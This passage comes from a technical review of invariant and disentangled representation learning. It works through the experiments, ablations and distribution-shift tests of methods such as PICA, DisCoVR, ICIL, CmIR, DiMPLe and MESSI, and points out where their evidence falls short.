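The same paper tests a linear method, PICA, on an example we can check by hand. Three measurements equal (1,1,1) times an invariant factor plus (1,1,−1) times an environmental factor, plus a little noise. The environmental factor has variance 10 in one environment and 2 in the other. PICA subtracts one environment's covariance matrix from the other's, keeps the directions that the difference maps to zero, and picks the one with the most variance. This gives the weights (1,1,2), up to scale. The weighted sum contains the invariant factor 1 +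 1 + 2 = 4 times and the environmental factor 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 times, so the separation is exact apart from noise.

PICA's condition is usefully stricter than invariance. Suppose two independent environmental features have variances 10 and 2 in one environment, and 2 and 10 in the other. Their sum has variance 12 in both, so it looks invariant, but PICA rejects it. Norman and Meir treat the two conditions as equivalent, which is true only if the environmental features all become more variable or all become less variable between environments.

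### DisCoVR and its ablations

*Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Slavutsky, Beker and colleagues, 2026) presents DisCoVR, a model designed partly to prevent an empty Z. The paper notes that an earlier model, CSVAE, reconstructed the input from U alone, so nothing kept Z informative. DisCoVR has one decoder that uses both codes and another that uses only Z. Reconstruction from Z alone also favors putting environment-specific features in Z, so the model needs an adversarial classifier to remove them.

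They measured this conflict on a "Swiss roll", a sheet of 20,000 points rolled into a spiral. Each half of the roll's length was an environment, and they flipped 30% of the environment labels at random. Z should hold the position on the spiral and U the position along the roll. The table gives nearest-neighbour estimates of mutual information, in nats, as the weight on the adversary increases:

| Adversary weight | Environment in Z | Environment in U | Shared by Z and U |
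|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.049 | 0.000 | 0.887 |
| 4 | 0.052 | 0.000 | 0.480 |
| 6 | 0.007 | 0.045 | 0.179 |
| 8 | 0.000 | 0.050 | 0.032 |

At weights up to 4, all the measured environment information was in the wrong code. It moved to U at a weight between 4 and 6. In the two-bit example of shape and colour, the objective also favours the intended split only once the invariance weight passes a threshold. Slavutsky and colleagues don't report the spread over repeated runs for this table, so exactly where the change happens is uncertain.

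Because some labels are flipped, a U that depends only on the input can predict the recorded environment at most 70% of the time. A higher score means that U contains information copied from the label. This happened with HCSVAE, an extension of CSVAE whose prior for U also differs between environments. CCVAE, another earlier model, failed by duplication.

| Nearest-neighbour estimate, in nats | Environment in Z | Environment in U | Shared by Z and U |
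|---|---|---|---|
| HCSVAE | 0.001 | 0.641 | 0.005 |
| CCVAE | 0.040 | 0.030 | 2.952 |
| DisCoVR | 0.000 | 0.049 | 0.029 |
| True factors | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.000 |

HCSVAE looks best by the usual criteria because its Z contains almost nothing about the environment, its U identifies the environment nearly perfectly, and its codes share less information than DisCoVR's. But its value of 0.641 is far too high, which we can tell only because the correct value, 0.055, is known. VIAE's prior for U has the same feature as HCSVAE's, and its datasets had no flipped labels, so its experiments could not have exposed the problem.

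DisCoVR avoids copying because it centres the prior for U on the average Z code of each environment. Once Z is invariant, these centres coincide and recording the label in U is penalised. Slavutsky and colleagues report that U became redundant with Z when they replaced this prior with a standard Gaussian. This result is puzzling because the two priors are nearly identical if Z is invariant and centred on zero. DisCoVR's prior may therefore help by changing the course of training rather than the final optimum.

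The choice of estimator also affects how much shared information is measured. For CCVAE, the neural estimator MINE gave 0.507 nats, while the nearest-neighbour method gave 2.952, so a penalty based on MINE would have captured only about a sixth of the duplication. Both estimators gave the same result for which models shared the most information.

### Correct codes that share information

In another of Slavutsky and colleagues' tests, the input is a single number, x = c + v, where c and v are independent standard Gaussians. The sign of v determines the environment, so c belongs in Z and v in U. Given x alone, the posterior for each factor is a Gaussian with mean x/2 and variance ½. If we draw Z and U from these posteriors, independently given x, each has variance 1 and their covariance is ½. Their mutual information is therefore −½ ln(1 − ¼) = 0.144 nats, although the mutual information between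 c and v is zero.

Slavutsky and colleagues measured mutual information of 0.144 for the correct codes and 0.108 for DisCoVR, while four of the six rival models scored 0.001 or less. Those four would do best under a strong mutual-information penalty, yet their Z codes were much further from the correct distribution. So the penalty can favor worse codes even when the factors are independent, if the input does not determine them exactly.

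In two of the four models, CCVAE and DIVA, the share of environment information held in U rather than Z averaged 0.800 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 0.400. A share between 0 and 1 can have that mean and standard deviation only if it equals 1 in eight runs and 0 in two, so in two runs all the measured environment information was in Z. Neither model has an adversary acting on Z, and the random seed seems to have determined which code held the environment information.

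DisCoVR did less well at capturing environment information in U. The environment labels in this test are exact, so the correct U reveals them almost completely, carrying 0.643 nats of information about them. DisCoVR's U carried only 0.151 nats. The prior that protects U from noisy labels apparently also limits how much U learns from accurate ones.

### What the two designs exclude

| Degenerate split | VIAE | DisCoVR |
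|---|---|---|
| Z is empty | Not excluded; the digit probe on Z would reveal it | Excluded by reconstruction from Z |
| Z holds the whole input | Discouraged by the price of environment information; the probe on Z is linear | Excluded if the adversary is strong enough |
| U repeats Z | Discouraged by paying twice; the digit probe on U found leakage | Discouraged by paying twice; estimates of shared information would reveal it |
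| U holds only the environment's name | Not excluded and not detectable in these tests | Discouraged by the prior; flipped labels would reveal it |
| U reverses the environment feature for some inputs | Discouraged by the labelled prior; the environment probe on U would reveal it | Not excluded; environment information in U would fall |

The check in DisCoVR's image experiments is weaker. Slavutsky and colleagues duplicated each MNIST digit and removed the red channel from one copy and the green from the other, leaving the digit's shape in the blue channel of both. An image decoded from an invariant Z should average the two colours. With 30% of the labels flipped, DisCoVR's images differed from this average by 0.087, compared with 0.099 for the next-best model. With no labels flipped, several models tied at about 0.065.

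But DisCoVR's adversary takes the image decoded from Z as input, not Z itself. The decoder can satisfy the adversarial penalty by leaving colour out of the image even if Z still contains it, so averaged colours do not prove that Z has lost the colour information. Slavutsky and colleagues got similar results with a classifier applied directly to Z, but only after much more tuning.

They also prove that their objective has a unique solution, but this does not show that the codes are identifiable, because the proof holds the decoders fixed. Degenerate splits arise when the encoder and decoder change together. For example, rotating Z and building the opposite rotation into both decoders leaves every reconstruction the same.

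### Correlated factors

All of these digit datasets pair every digit with every colour or square equally often. Träuble and colleagues instead made two factors, such as an object's size and the viewing angle, correlate in synthetic image datasets. A parameter σ controlled how far the two factors could deviate from a linear relationship, where 0.2 gave the strongest correlation and infinity gave none. For each setting they trained 180 models, using six kinds of variational autoencoder with six hyperparameter values and five random seeds.

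These models have a single code with independent coordinates. Träuble and colleagues prove that when the factors are correlated, such a model can match the data perfectly only by mixing the factors in its coordinates. If it gave each factor its own coordinate, it would generate combinations of factors that don't occur in the data.

For example, two Gaussian factors with variance 1 and correlation 0.8 have an independent sum and difference, so a model that encodes the sum and difference can fit the data exactly. A model that encodes the factors separately and treats them as independent fits worse by their mutual information, which is −½ ln(1 − 0.64) = 0.51 nats per example. If the factors were independent, the separate encoding would be one of many equally good solutions.

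The trained networks followed this pattern. Of the 180 models, even the one with the best DCI score at σ = 0.2 mixed size and angle across two coordinates. One coordinate followed the line along which the two factors vary together, and the other ran across it.

Träuble and colleagues found that a small number of labels can realign the code after training, and that pairs of images that share some factors can prevent the mixing during training. Both remedies add information that the correlated images do not provide. However, pairs may be impossible to collect if a factor is a person's sex or race, which nobody can vary while holding the rest fixed.

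Labels are not enough if the objective still demands independent codes, as the linear problem of Funke and colleagues showed.

### A light tunnel

Synthetic images are usually free of noise, and their designers often choose them to suit a method's assumptions. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) replaced the renderer with a physical device. A lamp with red, green and blue settings shines through two rotating polarisers onto a camera, and several sensors record light, current and angles. The true factors are the three colour settings and the two polariser angles. Because the researchers control these factors, they can impose any causal structure on them and compare what a method recovers with the truth.

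In this simple device, pixel brightness rises roughly in proportion to the lamp settings until the camera saturates, and the polarisers dim the light by a known function of the angle between them. An ordinary supervised network recovers all five settings from held-out images, so the images contain the information needed to identify them.

Gamella and colleagues first tried a contrastive method from 2023 that learns from interventions. They collected 10,000 images in each of six environments, one undisturbed and five that each had a shift in a single factor. They then repeated the experiment with images from a small network that simulates the tunnel without noise.

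| | Real images | Simulated images |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of recovered with true factors (1 is perfect) | 0.285 ± 0.054 | 0.891 ± 0.005 |
| Errors in the recovered causal graph | 7.6 ± 0.9 | 2.0 ± 0.0 |

The simulated images look very much like the real ones and differ mainly in noise. The lamp flickers 2,000 times a second, the camera adds its own noise, and the polarisers change how strong both are relative to the signal. The method assumes that the factors determine the image exactly. Gamella and colleagues suggest that noise makes it hard to detect which factor an intervention changed.

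Another method compares different sets of measurements taken at the same moment and extracts the factors they share. It failed to separate the two polariser angles, even when one of the sets included a sensor reading that tracks one angle almost perfectly. A third method, which uses time series, did not recover the factors consistently either. Most of the methods also had trouble on the simulated data, so noise cannot fully explain the failures.

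None of these systems uses the three-penalty objective, and the test requires each factor to be recovered individually, which is more than that objective is meant to achieve. The result is still relevant because VIAE and DisCoVR also learn a decoder from codes to images, and their tests on coloured digits use the same kind of noise-free data on which the contrastive method scored 0.891.

### From known factors to real data

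When the factors are known, researchers know what score to aim for. On the Swiss roll, U should contain 0.055 nats of information about the environment, so 0.64 nats is clearly too much. For hospital records the right amount is unknown, so 0.64 nats would look like a success.

Success on such data transfers poorly for a related reason. Designers usually assign colours or squares independently of the digit so that the correct separation is known. This removes the conflict between independent codes and correlated factors, so a method can succeed without being tested on the correlated factors that motivate it. The environment-specific feature also tends to take a single value in each environment, so the environment's label gives as much information as the feature itself.

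Gamella and colleagues argue that only failure on their tunnel is truly informative, because a method that cannot handle so simple a system is unlikely to handle a harder one. That is mostly right, but a method may fail because of its implementation rather than its underlying idea. They found that preprocessing and network architecture drastically affected some methods, and they needed the original researchers' help to get two of the three running.

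## Ablations and distribution-shift tests in applied systems

Researchers working with hospital records or videos of speakers do not know the true factors, so they judge a separation method by its predictions. They measure accuracy in an environment that differs from the training environments, or they run an ablation, in which they remove one penalty, retrain and measure how far accuracy falls. Both tests measure the invariant code Z only through the predictor that uses it, so different codes can give the same result. In the variant of the two-bit example where colour copies shape, a code that holds only shape and a code that holds both bits give the same 75% accuracy in every environment.

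### Copying an expert's decisions

Bica and colleagues tested ICIL, their imitation-learning system, on four control tasks and one medical task. In three of the control tasks (Acrobot, CartPole and LunarLander), the expert was a trained agent, and they added three noise variables to each observation. These were the last three state variables multiplied by a constant, which was 1 in one training environment and 2 in the other. In each test environment, the constant was a random number between −1 and 1.

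In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the pole's angle is one of the copied variables. A rule such as "push towards the side the pole leans to" works as well with the copied angle as with the original in both training environments, because multiplying the angle by 1 or 2 does not change its sign. Half of the test constants are negative, and they flip the copied angle's sign, so a rule that uses it pushes the cart the wrong way.

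With 1 to 20 demonstrations from each training environment, ICIL earned a higher average return in the test environments than the other methods. On CartPole, behaviour cloning, which is ordinary supervised learning of the expert's actions, did well in a training environment but failed in new ones. Adding the IRMv1 penalty to existing imitation methods generally did not improve them and made training less stable.

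These tasks test generalisation but hardly test separation, because the environment code U has almost no information to encode. If Z contains the state, Z and the constant determine every noise variable. Given Z, the only uncertainty left in the observation is which of the two training environments it came from, so H(U | Z) is at most 1 bit. If U is also independent of Z, then H(U) = H(U | Z), so U holds at most 1 bit. Each environment has its own encoder for U, which can supply that bit without using the observation.

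ICIL's invariance penalty does not fully exclude the copies either. The sign of the copied angle has the same distribution in both training environments, so the environment classifier cannot use it to tell them apart. ICIL may have avoided the copies because most functions of a copied variable also reflect its doubled size, which the classifier can use.

The fourth control task, the video game BeamRider, has a similar limitation. The researchers rotated every frame 10 degrees left in one training environment and 10 degrees right in the other, and did not rotate the test frames. U again only has to identify the environment, and the test condition lies midway between the two training conditions.

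The medical task used intensive-care records from the MIMIC-III database, with 2,000 patients in each of two training environments and one test environment. The label was the clinician's decision to use a mechanical ventilator. ICIL matched the clinician's decision 85.5% of the time in the test environment, compared with 79.4% for the best baseline and 78.3% for behaviour cloning. The standard deviations over ten runs were at most 0.4 points.

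The records are real, but the shift is artificial. Bica and colleagues added 20 noise variables that were "the same as the expert actions" with probability 0.1 and 0.2 in the training environments and 0.8 in the test environment. The paper does not specify the values in the remaining cases, and the meaning of the result depends on them:

- If the remaining values are the opposite of the action, and the variables err independently, then reversing a majority vote of the 20 predicts the action almost perfectly in training. In the test environment, it is right less than 1% of the time. Behaviour cloning could not have reached 78.3% if it had relied on these variables, yet ordinary training should have made it do so.
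- If the remaining values are random, each variable agrees with the action 55% and 60% of the time in training and 90% in testing. Relying on the noise would then help in the test environment.

A policy trained without the noise variables would have given a reference point, but the results do not include one.

Bica and colleagues ran their ablation on CartPole. Removing any term of the loss lowered the return, and removing the invariance penalty lowered it most. A lower return does not by itself show that a term separates anything, because one of the terms trains only the policy and has no effect on the codes. Removing the mutual-information penalty lowered the return even though a U independent of Z had almost nothing to encode. Without this penalty, U can copy the state and the decoder can ignore Z, so Z may not benefit from learning to predict the next observation. The penalty could therefore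 have helped by keeping the state in Z, without removing any copies from Z.

### Sentiment in videos

Mai and Han's ablation of their sentiment system, CmIR, covers all three penalties. They ran it on CMU-MOSI, a dataset of about 2,000 video clips with sentiment scores from −3 to 3.

| Version | Accuracy, positive or negative | Accuracy, seven classes | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 89.6% | 49.8% | 0.616 |
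| Without reconstruction | 88.1% | 47.7% | 0.623 |
| Without the mutual-information penalty | 86.9% | 45.7% | 0.671 |
| Without invariance | 86.7% | 45.7% | 0.652 |
| Raw features, no separate codes | 85.8% | 46.3% | 0.681 |

In Mai and Han's ablations, removing each of the three penalties separately lowers binary accuracy by 1.5, 2.7 and 2.9 points. These drops add up to 7.1 points, but removing the whole framework lowers accuracy by only 3.8. The size of a drop therefore doesn't measure how much a penalty contributes, although Mai and Han conclude that each penalty is needed and that invariance is the core of the method. On seven classes, removing either the invariance or the mutual-information penalty makes the system do worse than one with no separate codes.

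One explanation is that the penalties depend on one another, as the argument for combining them implies. Another is that their weights suit only the full system. Mai and Han chose CmIR's settings by trying 50 random configurations on validation data, and they describe no separate search for the reduced versions. The version in the last row also lacks the encoders, so it differs in the number of layers as well as in the penalties.

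Mai and Han tested CmIR under distribution shift on a version of CMU-MOSI whose creators had searched for a test set in which words and sentiment are related differently than in training. CmIR classified 84.4% of the clips correctly as positive or negative. The best earlier method, GEAR, which gives less weight to heavily biased training examples, reached 82.1%. CmIR led ITHP, a strong general model, by 1.1 points on the standard data and 3.1 on the shifted data. With seven sentiment classes, the lead grew from 2.1 points to 7.2.

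This is good evidence that CmIR is more robust than its competitors to a change in how words relate to sentiment. It is less clear that the invariance penalty is the reason, because a word, like a smile, has the same relation to sentiment at every level of CmIR's artificial noise.

Mai and Han also varied the noise intensity on the shifted data from 0.0000001 to 1, and binary accuracy stayed between 82.8% and 84.6%. When the noise is weak, the difference between a clean code and a noisy one shrinks in proportion to the noise, and so does the gradient of the penalty. At 0.0000001, the penalty is about a million times weaker than at the default of 0.1, and the noise is close to single-precision rounding error. Noise this weak cannot simulate a new environment, yet CmIR still did better than GEAR.

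At a still lower noise intensity, accuracy fell to 79.7%. Mai and Han attribute the drop to noise too weak to simulate diverse environments, but the penalty should already have been negligible at the next higher intensity. A drop of this size could also come from variation between training runs, or from some other difference between the two encoder passes, such as dropout, which switches off random units during training.

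The tests with corrupted features are closer to what the penalty trains for. Mai and Han added Gaussian noise to the training features, then tested on features corrupted by Laplace noise or random deletion. On CMU-MOSI, CmIR averaged 86.7% over seven levels of corruption, compared with 86.2% for the best baseline. The difference in mean absolute error was larger, with 0.685 for CmIR and 0.837 for the lowest baseline error. However, a system trained to give similar codes for clean and noisy inputs should be robust to noise whether or not its codes separate causal features from other features.

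Accuracy on the shifted data fell when Mai and Han made the reconstruction or mutual-information weight too large. They suggest that these terms probably dominated training at the expense of invariance and prediction. Their theorem, however, requires all three penalty weights to grow without limit.

### What else can cause a drop

A short calculation shows how CmIR's invariance penalty could improve accuracy without separating anything. Suppose the encoder is linear and wᵢ is the weight vector for coordinate i of the invariant code. Adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation α to every feature changes this coordinate by a Gaussian amount with standard deviation α‖wᵢ‖. The average absolute change is α√(2/π)·‖wᵢ‖, so with one noisy copy per clip, as on CMU-MOSI, the expected penalty is

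α√(2/π) · Σᵢ ‖wᵢ‖.

This is a penalty on the size of the weights, a standard way to reduce overfitting, and it treats causal and spurious features identically. CmIR's encoder has several layers, so the penalty limits how steeply the code responds to its input instead of limiting the weights directly. In either case, removing the penalty could lower accuracy on a dataset of 2,000 clips even if the models trained with and without it relied equally on smiles.

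The mutual-information penalty can also act as a regulariser, because it restricts which pairs of codes the encoder may produce. Reconstruction gives the encoder a second task, which may help it keep useful features that it could not learn from a small labelled dataset alone.

Accuracy can also stay about the same when the constraint on the code changes. Mai and Han compared their penalty, which matches codes, with the looser alternative of matching predictions. Matching predictions gave 90.1% binary accuracy on CMU-MOSI and 79.7% on a sarcasm dataset, compared with 89.6% and 80.0% for matching codes. The two versions may have learned quite different codes, which these scores would not show.

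Mai and Han compared ten runs of CmIR with ten of ITHP and found a statistically significant difference in accuracy. Random variation is therefore unlikely to explain CmIR's lead, but the test does not show which part of the system produced it. To tell whether an ablation affects separation, researchers would have to run a probe for smiling on both the full and the reduced systems.

### A recommender and an image classifier

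To test their product recommender, He and colleagues added its components one at a time. They ranked one product the user had chosen against 999 random ones and counted how often the chosen product appeared in the top ten. The table shows this rate for shoppers who had bought both sports goods and clothing.

| Version | Sports goods | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Basic recommender | 13.19% | 13.58% |
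| + alignment between the two shops | 17.32% | 18.94% |
| + mutual-information penalty (CLUB) | 20.30% | 22.10% |
| + reconstruction | 21.12% | 22.95% |
| + weighting of codes by candidate product | 21.25% | 23.73% |

The mutual-information penalty added about 3 points for each shop, and reconstruction added less than 1. The ablation added reconstruction only after the penalty, so reconstruction's contribution without the penalty is unknown. The test also used the same two shops as the training data, so it did not measure performance in a new environment. Because the recommender predicts from both kinds of code, a better ranking is not evidence that the first code excludes shop-specific content.

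In a 15-day test with 4.4 million active users on an online shopping platform, the system also had a click-through rate 7.18% higher than the existing model's. Few methods in this literature have been tested in practice at this scale. But the existing model had none of the cross-domain design, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from the penalties. In the offline comparison, the area under the ROC curve rose from 71.5 to 72.7, and the mutual-information and reconstruction penalties together accounted for 0.4 of the 1.2 points.

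*DiMPLe* (Rahman, Yaqub and Mahapatra, 2025) applies a related design to CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. It splits the image features and the text features each into an invariant code and a spurious code. It penalises dependence between the two codes given the class, measured with a conditional form of HSIC, and trains the spurious codes to give every class the same probability. It has no reconstruction penalty, so constant spurious codes satisfy both requirements.

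The researchers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and tested on four variants of it. CoOp-OOD is an earlier method that splits only the image features.

| Accuracy | Unmodified CLIP | CoOp-OOD | DiMPLe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (training source) | 66.7% | 38.7% | 69.7% |
| ImageNetV2 (new photographs) | 60.8% | 34.5% | 61.2% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 46.2% | 24.1% | 45.7% |
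| ImageNet-A (difficult photographs) | 47.8% | 25.5% | 44.1% |
| ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) | 74.0% | 27.8% | 73.9% |

DiMPLe is far better than CoOp-OOD, but CLIP without any separation beats it on three of the four shifted datasets. DiMPLe scores 3 points above CLIP on the source dataset, ImageNet, but 1 point below it on average across the four shifted datasets, so its training improved the fit to ImageNet without improving robustness.

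The choice of baseline matters even more for classes absent from training. Across 11 datasets, Rahman and colleagues report that DiMPLe's accuracy on these classes was 73.4%, compared with 29.0% for CoOp-OOD. DiMPLe also adds trainable inputs, called prompts, to the image encoder. When the researchers added the same kind of prompts to CoOp-OOD and kept its losses unchanged, its accuracy rose to 65.6%. The prompts can therefore account for most of the 44-point gain, leaving about 8 points for the remaining differences, including the separation of the text features.

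### Losing useful features

Strict invariance can also remove causes of the label, which Wang and colleagues call over-invariance in *DivIL*. They compare a code that holds all the invariant features with one that holds only some of them. The smaller code is over-invariant if it predicts the label as well as the full code in training but differently in the test environment. For example, if two kinds of retinal damage always occur together at the training clinics, a code that records only one of them predicts equally well there. But it will miss patients at a new clinic who have only the other kind.

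Wang and colleagues looked for the effect in simulated data with eight invariant features and eight spurious ones. Each invariant feature had a mean of +10 or −10, depending on the label, and a standard deviation between 0.1 and 5. To test each feature, they set all other inputs to zero and measured the size of the resulting code. Networks trained with IRMv1 or VREx (which penalises differences in loss between environments) responded strongly to some invariant features and weakly to others.

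This does not establish that the invariance penalties caused the neglect. A feature with mean ±10 and standard deviation 1 identifies the label almost without error, so a network trained by ERM would also gain little accuracy from using the others. Each of the noisiest features, with standard deviation 5, gives the right label 97.7% of the time on its own.

Their test on coloured digits gives clearer evidence. They trained networks on coloured images and tested them on grey versions, where only shape can help identify the digit.

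| Method | Reversed colours | Grey digits |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.2% | 70.7% |
| IRM | 65.3% | 66.7% |
| VREx | 67.1% | 69.0% |
| Fishr | 69.2% | 70.4% |

IRM greatly reduced the reliance on colour, but it was 4 points less accurate than ERM on grey digits, which suggests that it also made poorer use of shape. The drops in accuracy for VREx and for Fishr, which matches the gradients of the loss across environments, were within the variation between runs.

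IRM and VREx both scored below ERM on seven of eight graph datasets, including five of drug molecules. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but they show no benefit from the penalties.

DivIL adds a contrastive loss to an existing invariance method. The loss trains the network to assign similar codes to two altered versions of the same input and distinct codes to different inputs, which encourages it to keep more detail. On coloured digits, DivIL raised accuracy by 1.1 points for IRM and by less than 0.5 points for VREx and Fishr. It had a larger effect on a language task, where a GPT-2 model learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another and was then tested on sentences from new sources.

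| Training | Accuracy on new sources |
|---|---|
| ERM | 54.7% |
| IRM | 55.5% |
| DivIL | 59.2% |
| DivIL without the contrastive loss | 56.6% |
| DivIL without the invariance loss | 57.1% |

Removing the invariance loss lowers the score by 2.1 points, but the version without it is still 2.4 points better than ERM and 1.6 better than IRM. That improvement comes from the contrastive loss, which uses no environments. The "invariance loss" in this experiment was itself a contrastive loss that uses class labels, so the 2.1 points may not come from invariance across environments either.

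Adding environments can increase the loss of information. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) considers codes that have the same distribution in every environment among inputs with the same label. Adding an environment can rule out codes but cannot allow new ones, so the best remaining code has at most as much information about the label as the previous best. If a feature is reliable in photographs and paintings but not in sketches, adding sketches forces the code to drop it, even though it would help with a new set of paintings.

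The theorem does not distinguish this harm from the intended benefit. In the two-bit example, requiring invariance lowers the code's information about the label in the training data from 0.49 to 0.19 bits but raises test accuracy from 10% to 75%. A feature that is stable in only some environments may or may not be worth keeping, depending on the environment where the predictor will be used.

Nguyen and colleagues divided a fixed number of training images of rotated, coloured digits among more and more environments. As the number of environments grew, the accuracy of CORAL, which matches the means and covariances of codes across environments, first rose and then fell. With the lightest weight on matching, accuracy fell from a peak of 72.0% to 69.4% at the largest number of environments. With a weight 500 times as large, it fell from 67.7% to 59.8%.

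The steeper decline under stronger matching supports their account. But a fixed budget also means fewer images per environment, so the estimated means and covariances are less accurate, and a large weight amplifies those errors too.

The paper's own method, MESSI, enforces invariance only among environments that seem to share features. It uses a mixture of experts, a network with several small subnetworks and a router that sets how much each contributes to a prediction. Each expert aligns its codes only for the classes and environments that the router sends to it. On the digits, MESSI's accuracy peaked at 75.3% and fell to 73.5%.

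### Comparisons with tuned ERM

DomainBed is a collection of datasets and rules for comparing domain-generalisation methods. Researchers train models on all but one of a dataset's environments and test them on the one left out. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced it in 2020 and found that no method they tested beat carefully tuned ERM by more than about one point on average. Nguyen and colleagues report newer results, choosing all settings on held-out data from the training environments.

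| Method | Network | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | ResNet-50 | 83.8% | 66.6% | 47.2% | 41.6% | 59.8% |
| CORAL | ResNet-50 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 43.8% | 39.2% | 58.1% |
| Fishr | ResNet-50 | 85.5% | 68.6% | 47.4% | 41.7% | 60.8% |
| ERM | DeiT-S | 86.2% | 72.2% | 42.0% | 47.3% | 61.9% |
| MESSI | DeiT-S | 90.9% | 76.1% | 49.3% | 48.6% | 66.2% |

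With the older ResNet-50 network, CORAL scores below ERM and Fishr scores 1 point above it, much as in 2020. Replacing the network with DeiT-S, a transformer, raises ERM's average by 2.1 points, more than Fishr gains. Comparing methods is therefore informative only if they use the same network. When both use DeiT-S, MESSI averages 4.3 points above ERM, although on PACS it takes about 12 times as long to train as ERM on ResNet-50.

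None of these methods uses all three penalties, so the table gives evidence about invariance penalties, not the full objective. The results also depend on how settings are chosen. In the running example, the colour predictor scores 85% on a validation set from the training environments and the shape predictor scores 75%, so tuning on such data would select a weak invariance penalty or none. Tuning on the test environment would avoid this, but it uses information that a real application would not have.

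Nguyen and colleagues then compared versions of MESSI on PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. All versions used the same mixture of experts.

| Version | Accuracy on PACS |
|---|---|
| Prediction loss only | 89.1% |
| Alignment across all environments | 87.1% |
| Alignment of randomly chosen classes and environments | 87.0% |
| Alignment chosen by the router, without the losses that regulate routing | 89.0% |
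| Full MESSI | 90.9% |

The mixture of experts alone accounts for 2.9 of the 4.7 points by which MESSI beats ERM on this dataset. Aligning everything lowers the score by 2 points, which fits the argument about lost information. Letting the router choose the alignment avoids that drop, but it beats training on the prediction loss alone only with added losses that sharpen the router's choices and spread the inputs evenly over the experts.

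The version with random alignment is a particularly useful control because it keeps the same kind of penalty and changes only where it applies. Neither ICIL nor CmIR has a comparable control. One for ICIL would train with shuffled environment labels. If the return on CartPole stayed high, the penalty would be helping for some reason other than invariance across the two environments. One for CmIR would apply the same noise penalty to a network with a single code and no decoder, which would show how much of the 89.6% requires two codes.
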